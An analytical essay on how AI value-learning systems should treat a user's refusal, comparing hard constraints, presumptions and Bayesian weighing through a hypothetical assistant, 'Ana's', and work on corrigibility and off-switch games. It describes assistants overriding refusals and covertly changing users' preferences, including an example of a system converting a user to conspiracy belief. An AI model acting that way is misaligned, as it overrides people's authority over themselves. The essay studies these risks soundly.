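# Stated refusals in AI value learning: hard constraint, defeasible presumption or evidence

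## What it means to refuse a value-learning system

Value learning is an approach to building artificial intelligence in which the system infers what a person wants from their words and behaviour and acts on that estimate, rather than on a goal someone has specified exactly in advance. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the name "value learning problem" to Nate Soares, a researcher in AI safety. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known technique, a person and a machine play a cooperative game in which the machine learns the person's aims through imitation and teaching.

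Value-learning systems infer what people want because instructions leave things out. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent may book a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller never ruled that out, probably because it did not occur to them that they had to. An agent with some estimate of what the traveller cares about would do better than one with only the instruction.

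Much of the technical work bases its estimate on behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and infers a reward function, a scoring of outcomes under which the behaviour makes sense. People make mistakes, so researchers usually assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and err less as the stakes rise. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common version, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(E[U(c)]/β), where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice and β is the noise level. When β is near zero, the person almost always picks the best option, and when it is very large, they choose almost at random. Many papers, including that one, use β for the inverse quantity, which rises as the person gets more reliable.

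A system built this way will sometimes reach a conclusion that the person denies, and it may have grounds for trusting its own estimate more. Ellis and Huang had 267 subjects choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. One agent, running on the language model Claude Opus 4.5, was given a subject's choices and predicted 74% of the subjects' later choices. Another was given the subject's instructions and predicted 71%. The first agent needed only two observed choices to match the second. When subjects had to hand their decisions to one of the two agents, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

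This result is limited evidence. The gap is three points, it comes from a laboratory task about gambling, and a quarter of the subjects conveyed their preferences better in their own words. When an AI facing the same problems wrote the instructions, the gap almost disappeared, so Ellis and Huang attribute most of it to the difficulty of putting preferences into prose. Saying "no" doesn't require that skill. Still, a designer who sees results like these could well conclude that what people say is the weaker evidence, and might then discount their refusals too.

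### Stated, revealed and ideal preferences

Whether the system and the person really disagree depends on what "preference" means, and the literature often uses the word loosely. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a substitute. Dan Hendrycks's textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024) is more careful and distinguishes three kinds of preference.

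A stated preference is what a person says they want, such as the film you name when a friend asks which one you would like to see. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from a person's choices. A diner who orders a salad when steak and spaghetti are also on the menu reveals a preference for the salad, at least on that occasion. An ideal preference, which some writers call an extrapolated preference, is what a person would want with more information, better reasoning or more reflection. Someone who buys a used car that turns out to be defective chose that car, and may have said they wanted it, but would have wanted a different one if they had seen a mechanic's report.

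What people say they want, what they do and what they would want if fully informed often differ. The textbook's example is a person who says they want to eat healthily, never does, and would do so if they fully understood the costs and benefits. Their words agree with their ideal preference and only their behaviour conflicts with it, so a system that discounts the behaviour is at least arguably on their side. The same goes for the smoker who wants to quit. A refusal creates a less comfortable case, in which the system's estimate of the ideal preference conflicts with what the person says.

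Words can mislead, as when people overstate their commitment to recycling in surveys because it sounds good. But ideal preferences have a weakness that the other two lack, because nobody ever observes one. A system has to construct it from what the person says and does, plus some theory of which errors to correct. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* concedes that there may be several ways of idealising the same person, with different results. It also imagines a country music fan whose ideal preference turns out to be opera and who is miserable at the opera. Perhaps a proper idealisation would never produce such a result, but no one has a procedure that guarantees this.

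### What a refusal can be about

A refusal is an explicit statement that the system must not do something to or for the speaker. A speaker who says "No coffee" refuses a particular option. The assistant complies by not bringing coffee, which doesn't change how much the speaker likes coffee.

"Leave me as I am" is a refusal to be changed as a person. It rules out acts whose aim, or foreseeable effect, is to change the speaker's habits, tastes or goals. It can rule out one act and allow a similar one. Forwarding a single dinner invitation to a solitary person gives them an option they can decline, but arranging a dinner every week so that they get used to company is an attempt to change them.

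A person may also object to being modelled or extrapolated at all: "Stop trying to work out what I would really want." Participants in the user study *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) wanted milder forms of this control over what a language model infers about them. These included correction, which lets them withdraw or revise a wrong inference, and restriction, which lets the system keep an inference but not use it or pass it on freely. According to the literature review *AI-driven Personalized Privacy Assistants* (2025), Article 21 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to object to profiling. The experts in *Acceptability of AI Assistants for Privacy* (2025) thought users should be able to opt out of a privacy assistant's data collection and processing and, ideally, still use the service. One of them understood opting out as refusing to delegate privacy decisions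 to an assistant in the first place.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) offers one reason someone might refuse to be modelled by a system that is trying to help. Systems can use data that a person willingly shared to make predictions that later narrow the person's options. For instance, a prediction that someone prefers to be alone could mean that they stop hearing about parties.

A refusal to be modelled is awkward for any system that decides how much a refusal should count, because the system needs a model of the speaker to decide. It can't comply fully either, since understanding the refusal requires some guess about what the speaker means. A workable form of compliance probably has to limit which inferences the system draws and how it uses them, much like what the participants who asked for restriction had in mind.

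### Why "leave me as I am" is harder than "no coffee"

If the assistant brings the coffee anyway, the person who refused it still has the same tastes and can say whether that was a mistake. But if the assistant changes the person, their later judgment of the change is partly a product of it.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state this problem mathematically. The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, scores every step with one fixed reward function R. They replace R with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including their preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate things. The system's actions can change θ, so the person can score the same step differently before and after the change. If no course of action is best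 according to every θ that the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and the mathematics does not determine what the system should do.

In their example, Bob has an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. He now wants never to see them, even if he later becomes a believer. If he did become one, he would want to see them always, even if he later stopped believing. The original Bob scores the first exposure at −100, and the believer scores each later one at +100. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment has a total of zero after two steps and +100 after three, so over three or more steps it does best by converting him.

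Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences fixes this for the original Bob. But if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, then under the same rule, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that all of them either risk influence the person would not want or are so cautious that in many settings they permit no action. One objective allows only policies that every reachable version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, which in Bob's case leaves only inaction.

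Carroll and colleagues agree that there is a strong intuition that the believer's approval in Bob's case came about in the wrong way, but they point out that another story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. For example, a child may hate piano lessons but be glad of them as an adult pianist. The judgement about which self has authority comes from outside the model, so a system that has only the scores cannot recover it.

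The sentence "leave me as I am" is also ambiguous. It can mean "do not act to change me" or "keep me this way". Under the first reading, the speaker remains free to change on their own, and the system must only avoid being the cause. Under the second, the system would resist even changes the speaker made independently, as in the rule that drags Bob back. The first reading is surely the natural one, but it depends on a baseline. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's preferences evolve with the system acting and how they would have evolved had it done nothing. Applying that definition requires saying what "doing nothing" means for an assistant that already handles someone's calendar, and Carroll and colleagues admit that the baseline is hard to pin down in practice.

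On either reading, the refusal expresses a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences or about how others interpret or change them. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that their formalism can represent such preferences only indirectly. They suggest letting reward functions score changes from one reward function to another. Without this or something similar, a system has no direct way to record the refusal.

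Asking the person later does not solve the problem. Economists and lawyers test nudges, the small changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forbidding anything, by asking whether they make people better off, as judged by themselves. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds the test ambiguous and distinguishes people who already have clear preferences, which a nudge helps them satisfy, from people with a self-control problem. Either sort of person could say "Leave me as I am." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes transformative experiences, such as falling in love, as changing both what a person knows and features such as their core preferences and life goals. For decisions about such experiences, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no unique answer, because people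 might be happy with their choice either way. If so, a person's contentment after an assistant has changed them is poor evidence that the assistant was right to do so.

### Three designs, and the case of Ana

The designs below differ over what a refusal is. It could be a report about what would be good for the speaker, which can be mistaken and which better information can correct. But if a refusal is an exercise of the speaker's authority over their own life, it can bind the system even when the speaker is mistaken. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant rather than try to match preferences. On such a view, the assistant might be obliged to comply with a refusal regardless of what it indicates about the person's interests.

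| Design | What the refusal does | What can outweigh it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Removes the refused action from the system's options | Nothing the system infers, though the person can withdraw the refusal | The person |
| Presumption | Settles the matter unless a defeater applies | A specified ground, such as false information, duress or incapacity, or very strong evidence | The person, unless someone finds a defeater |
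| Weighing | Counts as one observation about what the person would want under ideal conditions | Any strong enough evidence on the other side | The system |

The presumption design depends heavily on who certifies the defeaters. If the system itself does, the design can move towards weighing. Under the simplest form of weighing, the plain evidence rule, the system acts after a refusal whenever the expected value of acting, updated on the refusal, is above zero. Under any design, doing what the person refused is an override.

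Suppose Ana spends most evenings alone and has an assistant that manages her calendar and suggests things to do. The assistant's model assigns a probability of 0.9 that steering her out of her solitary habits would be worth +10 to her, and 0.1 that it would be worth −20. The expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = +7, while doing nothing is worth 0. Ana says "leave me as I am". The numbers are invented, and the units are only for comparing the two options.

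Unlike those of the smoker who wants to quit, Ana's words and behaviour agree, and only the assistant's estimate of her ideal preference conflicts with them. The example also favours the assistant by assuming that "worth +10 to her" has a definite meaning, worth by her ideal preferences, though Bob's case shows how much that assumption can obscure.

The example also gives the assistant the sizes of the numbers. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who infers the preferences of someone still discovering them, like a film recommender whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best, but no method guarantees that it learns the full set of values behind the choice. A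 guarantee is possible under the stronger assumption that the person's choices converge on the noisily rational pattern. Ana's assistant needs the values themselves, because replacing the −20 with −50 would cut its expected gain from +7 to +4, and replacing it with −100 would turn the gain into a loss.

Under the weighing design, the +7 was calculated before Ana spoke, so the assistant still has to estimate how likely she would be to say those words if the change would help her, and how likely if it would hurt her. Under the presumption design, the assistant checks whether Ana is misinformed, under pressure or unable to decide for herself, and a favourable expected value is not grounds for overriding her refusal. Under the constraint design, the expected value is irrelevant once she has refused.

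## Treating the refusal as a hard constraint

The simplest way to make Ana's refusal binding is to remove the refused action from her assistant's options. Suppose the assistant can steer her out of her solitary habits (expected value +7), do nothing (0), or forward a single dinner invitation that she can ignore (say, +1). Before she speaks, it would choose steering. After she says "leave me as I am", it removes steering and forwards the invitation, the better of the two remaining options, and it would do the same even if it thought steering was worth +7,000.

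Deletion suits a single choice between labelled options. An assistant that acts every day for years needs a rule for whole courses of action, or policies. A constrained Markov decision process provides one by adding a limit on violations to the usual goal of maximising reward. The system picks the policy that maximises E[Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ γ^t C(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d. R is the reward for taking action a in state s, C is 1 if the action violates the refusal and 0 if it doesn't, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The limit d is the highest expected discounted number of violations that the designer will accept. Setting d to zero is equivalent to deletion, while a positive d allows some risk of violation.

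A system can also give compliance lexical priority, comparing options on compliance first and using value only to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a version that gives each act a pair of numbers. The first is −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the second is the act's ordinary value. Steering Ana scores (−1, +7), doing nothing (0, 0) and the invitation (0, +1), so the invitation again ranks first.

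These versions agree as long as the assistant knows which acts are violations. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that forwarding the invitation counts as an attempt to change Ana. Forwarding it then has an expected pair of (−0.01, +1), so lexical priority ranks it below doing nothing. A constrained process allows it if d is at least 0.01. Deletion can't be applied until someone decides whether forwarding the invitation counts as such an attempt.

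Subtracting a large penalty for overrides, say 1,000, does not have the same effect as a hard constraint. The assistant won't override Ana for a gain of 7, but it will as soon as it estimates the gain at more than 1,000, and a badly misspecified model could produce such an estimate. Lee-Stronach proves a general version of this in *Morality, Uncertainty*. If a theory maximises expected moral value and each good adds its value regardless of what else is true of the act, then the theory cannot keep a constraint, because enough goods will eventually add up to more than the penalty.

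The exception is a system whose other values have an upper limit. If everything the assistant does for Ana can count for at most 100 in total, a penalty of 1,000 stops it from knowingly overriding her. It will still accept some risk of an override, up to 10% for a gain of 100 and up to 0.7% for a gain of 7. Overman and Bayati report a similar result in *The Oversight Game* (2025) for an AI agent that chooses when to ask a human for oversight. A large enough penalty for safety violations recovers the best safe policy, but only under an additional condition.

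### A limit on actions, not on beliefs

A hard constraint limits what the system does, but the system can still learn from the refusal. Ana's refusal might lower the assistant's probability that steering would help her from 0.9 to 0.75, which would cut the expected value of steering from +7 to +2.5. The assistant can still believe that she is probably mistaken while not steering her. People do the same when they keep a promise they have come to think unwise.

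The system can use the new estimate wherever the refusal leaves a choice open. If Ana later asks whether she should go out more, the assistant can give its honest opinion. It can also recommend better things to do alone. So the system can treat the refusal as a hard constraint without ignoring evidence or assuming that people are always right about themselves.

To comply, the assistant still needs beliefs about Ana to tell which acts would violate her refusal. With a poor model of her, it could break the constraint without noticing. A refusal to be modelled is different, because making inferences about Ana is itself the act she refused.

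### Nozick's side constraints

Robert Nozick made the best-known case for limits of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He called them side constraints and contrasted them with goals. Pomona College's course notes, *Nozick on rights*, illustrate the contrast with a sheriff who can save ten innocent people by executing one. If his goal is to minimise the killing of innocents, he should carry out the execution. But if the right not to be killed is a side constraint, he must not, because the constraint limits what he himself may do.

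Suppose that several other apps are about to try to change Ana's habits against her wishes, and that her assistant could stop them only by covertly changing her tastes first. A system that aims to minimise overrides would make that change, but a system under a side constraint would not. The same reasoning applies when the violations to be prevented are the agent's own future ones. Tarsney (2018), in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, argues that on a side-constraint view one ought not to lie now even to avoid a situation in which one would certainly tell five equally wrong lies.

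The formal versions differ on this point. A lexical system that first minimises total violations over its lifetime would override Ana's refusal today to prevent five overrides next year, which is the trade Nozick rejects. To get a side constraint from a lexical ranking, the designer has to count only violations committed by the act being considered.

According to the Essential Scholars introduction to Nozick (2022), he accepts side constraints because they protect people's capacity to give their lives meaning by shaping them to an overall plan. "Leave me as I am" is a very direct use of that capacity. A side constraint only forbids acting against the capacity, so the assistant couldn't justify overriding Ana's refusal by arguing that company would make her better at shaping her life. That argument treats her capacity as a goal to promote.

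Still, the argument may establish less than Nozick needs. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". Ana's refusal counts for a great deal because her life is hers to shape, but it doesn't follow that nothing could outweigh it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that Nozick nearly takes back his absolutism in a footnote. The objection looks sound as ethics, but a designer also has reason to be strict because the system deciding when to make an exception is the same one whose judgement is in doubt.

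### Nayebi's corrigible agents

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is the most developed recent attempt to build this kind of priority into a machine. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In the basic model, the agent can act at once and disable its off switch, wait for a human to approve or refuse, or shut itself off. It gets five separate scores for deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact, and being useful. The agent maximises the weighted sum of these scores, with weights that decrease in that order (α1 > α2 > α3 > α4 > α5).

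A weighted sum can protect deference here because Nayebi limits usefulness to the range from −B to B. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting at once, so acting at once lowers the total by 2α1. It could add at most 2α3 for truthfulness, α4 for impact and 2Bα5 for usefulness. If 2α1 is larger than the sum of these gains, waiting scores higher however important the task is. Given this condition and two similar ones, Nayebi proves that every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimises its impact before it pursues usefulness.

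If deference and usefulness were the only considerations, Ana's numbers would give B = 20, because the largest stake is the possible loss of 20. If usefulness has a weight of 1, any weight above 20 on deference is enough. The designer must then keep the system from ever registering a stake above 20, for example by clipping larger estimates.

The proof holds whatever the human and the agent each know, and even if the human chooses rationally only some of the time. This improves on earlier versions of the off-switch game, where the agent waits only when waiting has a higher expected value, and giving the human more information can make the agent less willing to wait. Nayebi's agent still updates its beliefs about the world, but those beliefs cannot affect whether it defers.

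Applied to refusals, the theorem assumes an important step. Nayebi proves that the agent will ask the human, but that the agent obeys the answer is an assumption, built into the game by a rule that the action doesn't happen when the human says "off". An assistant with full access to Ana's calendar has no mechanism for blocking a refused action unless someone builds one.

The exact result also requires exact scores. If the agent's learned scores or its planning are imperfect, a small chance of violation remains. Nayebi bounds this probability by the size of the errors times a constant, which shrinks as the margins between the weights grow.

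The guarantee extends to many rounds only if each safety margin exceeds 2·B_max·γ/(1−γ), where B_max = α1 + α2 + α3 + α4 + Bα5. One of the margins is always smaller than α4, and B_max is always larger than 4α4 because the first three weights exceed the fourth. The condition therefore requires 8γ/(1−γ) < 1, so γ must be below 1/9. The next round must then count for less than a ninth as much as the present one, which makes the guarantee useless for an assistant that plans Ana's year. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights as γ approaches 1, but wider gaps also increase B_max, so that wouldn't satisfy the condition as written.

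Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee that the person benefits. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit implies the other, and guarantees benefit in the one-round game only by assuming, among other things, that the human refuses whenever acting would be worse in expectation, given what the human knows. For Ana, that would mean assuming that her refusals track her interests, which her assistant doubts.

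### Which acts does the refusal cover?

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, is more optimistic about prohibitions in general. Cheng argues that they are easier to learn than preferences because each is discrete and can be checked on its own, and because adding a new one never permits what an earlier one ruled out. The position paper presents no new experiments. It relies on other people's results, such as the finding that models trained in mathematics only by penalizing wrong answers did as well as models trained by standard methods. Cheng concedes that qualities like helpfulness and tone may be hard to specify through prohibitions.

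Cheng's examples are prohibitions like "do not fabricate citations". It is much less clear what would violate "Leave me as I am", since every conversation changes a person a little. If the assistant explains a tax form, Ana becomes slightly more confident about tax forms. The assistant can't speak to her at all if every such change is a violation, but if only an explicit programme of reform is, it can change her over several years with well-timed suggestions.

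Any line between these extremes needs a baseline, such as the inaction that Carroll and colleagues use. Nayebi's impact score uses a hypothetical inaction that leaves the world as it is. That assumption causes few problems in a one-round game, but over a year Ana will change on her own, and a frozen baseline would count those changes as impact. Such a baseline fits the request "keep me this way" better than "do not act to change me". Comparing Ana with a version of her who has no assistant is also wrong, because she has arranged her life around having one. The most sensible baseline is probably the ordinary service she was getting when she stated her refusal, minus anything the assistant chose for its effect on her.

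A defender of the constraint can then narrow it to cover only changes in Ana that the assistant uses as a means. To check whether an option relies on such a change, the designer could recompute its value with Ana's habits and tastes held fixed. If weekly dinners score well only because they would make her like company, the constraint rules them out. A dentist reminder still scores well, so it is allowed, even if it makes her a little more punctual.

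This resembles the doctrine of double effect in ethics, which forbids some harms when a person intends them but may allow them as foreseen side effects. Huemer illustrates a familiar loophole with a pilot who bombs a city to frighten the enemy into surrender and then pleads that harming innocent people was no part of his reason. The same excuse would cover an assistant built to maximise screen time if Ana became more isolated. So the constraint also has to cover large, foreseeable side effects, and someone has to decide what "large" means. A short list of forbidden acts that the assistant can follow exactly would probably protect Ana better than a broad ban that it has to interpret.

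### Withdrawal, conflict and harm to others

Cheng's prohibitions only accumulate, but a refusal belongs to the person who made it, and they can take it back. Nayebi's model doesn't capture this either, since shutdown in it is permanent. Explicit withdrawal is easy to handle: Ana says "find me some company", and the assistant restores the option. But suppose she just accepts three invitations in a month. If the assistant may infer from this that she has changed her mind, the constraint is only as strong as its inferences. A defender would therefore insist on explicit withdrawal, and on one that the assistant did nothing to bring about. (An assistant with something to gain from a withdrawal also has an incentive to prevent the refusal in the first place.)

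It is harder to decide when a refusal should expire. A remark Ana makes after a bad evening shouldn't bind the assistant for ten years, but if refusals lapse after a month, the assistant can get around them by waiting. One compromise is to set a review date that Ana knows about. On that date the assistant asks once whether she still refuses, and if she doesn't answer, the refusal stands. It asks only once because asking every week would put pressure on her.

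Refusals conflict less often than one might expect, because a system can comply with all of them as long as they only forbid acts and it can refrain from every forbidden act. Suppose Ana tells the assistant not to reveal where she spends her evenings, and her sister tells it not to lie to her about where Ana goes. The assistant can comply with both by saying nothing. Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* explains Nozick's view of the sheriff in the same way. The sheriff must not kill, but he has no duty to prevent others from killing, so he faces no conflict of requirements.

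However, inaction isn't always available. Suppose Ana and her sister share a club membership that the assistant manages. Ana says "don't renew my membership" and her sister says "don't let mine lapse". The assistant must either renew the membership or let it lapse, so deleting the refused options leaves it with none. Lee-Stronach shows that when every option is prohibited, theories that prohibit acts purely for their own features, without comparing the alternatives, treat the greater wrong and the lesser one alike. A lexical ranking still picks the lesser wrong if someone has specified which violation is worse.

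A hard constraint can also prevent the assistant from helping third parties. Suppose Ana's father depends on visits she no longer makes. Her refusal covers what the assistant does to her, so the assistant can still find him a carer. The constraint is a problem only if nothing short of changing Ana would help him. On Nozick's view, the assistant must still leave her alone, since it has no duty to prevent the harm. Many people would find this unacceptable if the harm were great enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a moderate position on which a constraint against killing gives way only to save 1,000 or more people. A designer who adopts a similar threshold gives the refusal a finite weight, though perhaps a very large one.

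### Small risks that add up

An assistant rarely knows for certain whether an act would violate a refusal. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) made this a well-known problem for absolute prohibitions, and Huemer sets out the possible responses. If the assistant must avoid every act that has any chance of being a violation, it can do almost nothing. Strict lexical priority has a similar effect because it minimises the probability of a violation whatever else is lost, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "implausibly fanatical". If the prohibition covers only acts that are certain to violate the refusal, it almost never applies.

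The remaining option is to set a threshold for the probability of a violation. Suppose the assistant may act whenever the chance of violating Ana's refusal is below 5%, and it sends her 100 messages, each with an independent 1% chance of violating it. Each message is allowed, but the chance that at least one violates her refusal is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

In Jackson and Smith's own example, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You may shoot a skier who is doing this on purpose but not one who is unaware of the danger. For each skier, the chance that they are innocent is just below your threshold, so you may shoot either. But the chance that at least one is innocent is above it, so you may not shoot both. The threshold would therefore rule out hitting both with a single bullet, even though it would permit two separate shots with the same result.

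*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) argues in reply that the constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to, so the threshold should apply to each person separately. This handles the skiers, and it suits refusals, which are personal. It doesn't help Ana, because all 100 messages go to her. It is also too permissive across many people. An assistant that took a 4.9% risk of overriding each of a million users would override about 49,000 of them on average without breaking the rule.

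The limit could instead apply to the whole sequence of acts, as in a constrained decision process. Five messages at 1% each put the total risk to Ana at 4.9%, and a sixth would raise it to 5.9%, so the assistant must stop at five, even though the sixth message is no riskier than the first. To send all 100, it would have to keep the risk of each to about 0.05%. Huemer objects that a cumulative limit would rule out almost any criminal justice system, since with enough trials the total risk will exceed any limit. This objection is less worrying when one assistant is dealing with one person. Unlike the sniper, the assistant can also ask Ana whether she would mind.

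Tarsney rejects cumulative limits and argues that each choice should be judged on its own. He also offers a principled way to set the threshold, using stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. Suppose the assistant assigns probability p to Ana's old refusal still standing. If we treat refusals as Tarsney treats promises, complying with a standing refusal is better than any ordinary benefit, and violating one is worse than any ordinary loss. Complying then has probability p of being worth at least +10, while steering has probability 0.9(1−p) of the same. Complying dominates once p ≥ 0.9(1−p), or when p is at least about 47%.

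Tarsney presents this kind of threshold as a minimum, but it would be very lax for Ana, since by itself it allows a 40% chance of overriding her. Judging each choice separately also suits software poorly, because whoever deploys the assistant makes one decision that covers all 100 messages and can work out the 63% in advance.

Lee-Stronach defends absolute constraints using the ceiling on other values described earlier, and this version handles accumulated risk better. With a penalty of 1,000, each message with a 1% risk has an expected penalty of 10. If everything the assistant does for Ana can count for at most 100 in total, fewer than ten such messages can be worth sending, and the total risk stays below 10%. Lee-Stronach justifies the ceiling by arguing that the value of doing good can depend on not doing wrong, so a benefit forced on Ana is worth less than the same benefit with her agreement.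 That is plausible for overrides, but it is harder to see why an ordinary favour should count for less because she has already had several. A designer who accepts the ceiling anyway can limit the total risk by choosing the penalty. Doubling it to 2,000 would keep the total risk below 5%.

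## Treating the refusal as evidence: the Bayesian update

Under the weighing design, Ana's refusal changes her assistant's estimate of U, the value to her of being steered out of her solitary habits compared with being left alone. The refusal doesn't remove any of the assistant's options.

The assistant starts from its prior, the probabilities it assigned before she spoke, of 0.9 that U is +10 and 0.1 that U is −20. It multiplies each probability by the likelihood of a refusal in that case, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives the posterior, the probabilities it should hold now that she has refused. It then applies the plain evidence rule to the posterior.

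The likelihoods come from assuming that Ana is noisily rational. She can accept the change, worth U, or refuse it, worth 0. Accepting therefore has a weight of exp(U/β) and refusing has a weight of exp(0), which is 1. So

P(refuse | U) = 1/(1 + exp(U/β))

If a change makes no difference to her, she refuses it half the time. A higher β moves the probability that she refuses any other change closer to one half.

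### The same words, three results

Suppose β is 5. If the change would be good for Ana, she refuses with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.119. If it would be bad, she refuses with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.9 × 0.119 = 0.107 and 0.1 × 0.982 = 0.098, so the posterior probability that the change is good is 0.107/(0.107 + 0.098), or about 0.522. Steering her now has an expected value of 0.522 × 10 − 0.478 × 20 = −4.3, so the assistant complies with her refusal.

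| Noise level β | Prior that the change is good | Posterior | Expected value of acting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | −4.3 | Complies |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.73 | +2.0 | Overrides |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.92 | +7.7 | Overrides |

Ana says the same five words in every row. Whether the assistant complies depends on the prior and β, which she never sees. With a prior of 0.9, the assistant switches from complying to overriding when β passes about 7.5. With β at 5, it switches when the prior passes about 0.94. The assistant could show her these numbers, but few people could say whether a β of 5 or 10 describes them better, so she would probably struggle to contest them.

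The formula also implies that a larger potential benefit can lower the expected value of acting despite a refusal. If the good outcome were worth +30 instead of +10, with β at 5 and a prior of 0.9, the expected value of acting would fall from −4.3 to −18.9. A noisily rational Ana would refuse something that good only about once in 400 times, so her refusal is very strong evidence that the change is bad.

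That inference is reasonable for coffee or flights but doubtful for changes to the person, where the largest benefits may be ones Ana can't appreciate until she has changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the noisily rational model describes how people fail to pick the best option and doesn't describe learning, so they have their learner choose by its current estimate of the rewards. Ana's refusal likewise depends on what she expects company to be like. If she hasn't eaten with friends for years, her estimate may be out of date, and staying at home won't correct it.

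### Where the noise level comes from

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a good argument for the shape of the formula. They show that if a designer knows only how far a person falls short of the best option on average, the noisily rational model is the distribution that adds no further assumption. The argument doesn't help the designer choose β. For a change worth +10, setting β to 5 means assuming that Ana loses about 1.2 points on average through mistaken refusals, and setting it to 10 means assuming that she loses about 2.7.

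Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, report that earlier work usually left out the rationality parameter, which sets it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. They instead estimated it by giving people a goal that the robot already knew and measuring how well those people pursued it. In simulations on small grids of coloured squares, a robot that used the estimate did much better than one that used the default when the simulated people were very noisy. In a study with seven real people, the estimate also seemed to help with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult to give, but it made little difference with easy comparisons.

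It is hard to see how anyone could calibrate Ana like this. The assistant would need cases in which it already knew whether changing her would be good, and then observe how often she refused. It can measure how reliably she turns down coffee she wouldn't enjoy, but that may reveal little about how she judges changes to herself. Calibration also failed to repair some systematic errors. When the simulated people were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen, the fitted value did no better than the default. If Ana is too gloomy about dinner parties, she makes the same mistake every time, and a larger β describes that badly. (What people say can also be biased in ways that what they do is not, which the formula ignores.)

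Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot estimate the noise to assume too much of it. A robot that assumes too little becomes overconfident and treats people's mistakes as evidence of what they want, whereas one that assumes too much stays uncertain. This advice is dangerous for Ana because it relies on a uniform prior, under which a robot that ignores the person remains undecided. Ana's assistant starts with a prior of 0.9, so the more noise it assumes in her refusal, the closer it stays to its original +7, and it steers her.

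*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying the parameter β from one observation to the next, so that feedback likely to be biased counts for less. The paper deals with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's comparisons of its outputs. Varying β is sensible when there is independent evidence of bias. But suppose the assistant thinks Ana's refusal is biased mainly because it conflicts with the assistant's own estimate. Adjusting β for that reason counts the prior twice, once as the prior and again as a reason to discount the evidence against it.

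### Reading a signal as a choice

So far Ana has had two options, accepting and refusing. Jeon and colleagues offer a general scheme for working out what the options were, called reward-rational implicit choice. It treats any human signal as an approximately rational choice from a choice set, which contains all the options the person had, whether or not anyone listed them. A grounding function then translates each option into robot behaviour, because a robot can score its own behaviour but cannot directly score a sentence or a button press.

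The clearest example is an off switch. A person can let a robot carry out its plan or switch it off, in which case it stands still from that moment on. If the person switches it off, the robot can infer that they probably prefer its behaviour so far followed by standing still to its carrying out the plan. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* interprets demonstrations, corrections, praise and even the state in which people leave a room in the same way, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) uses this approach for six kinds of feedback.

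The formula above considers only two options for Ana. Saying "leave me as I am" corresponds to a year of ordinary calendar service, and saying nothing corresponds to a year of steering. But she could have said many other things, and Jeon and colleagues treat language as a choice among all the utterances the speaker might have used. A robot that never moves would obey an instruction not to go into the water, but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Similarly, if Ana wanted the assistant to stop managing her calendar, she would probably have told it to stop, so it can continue.

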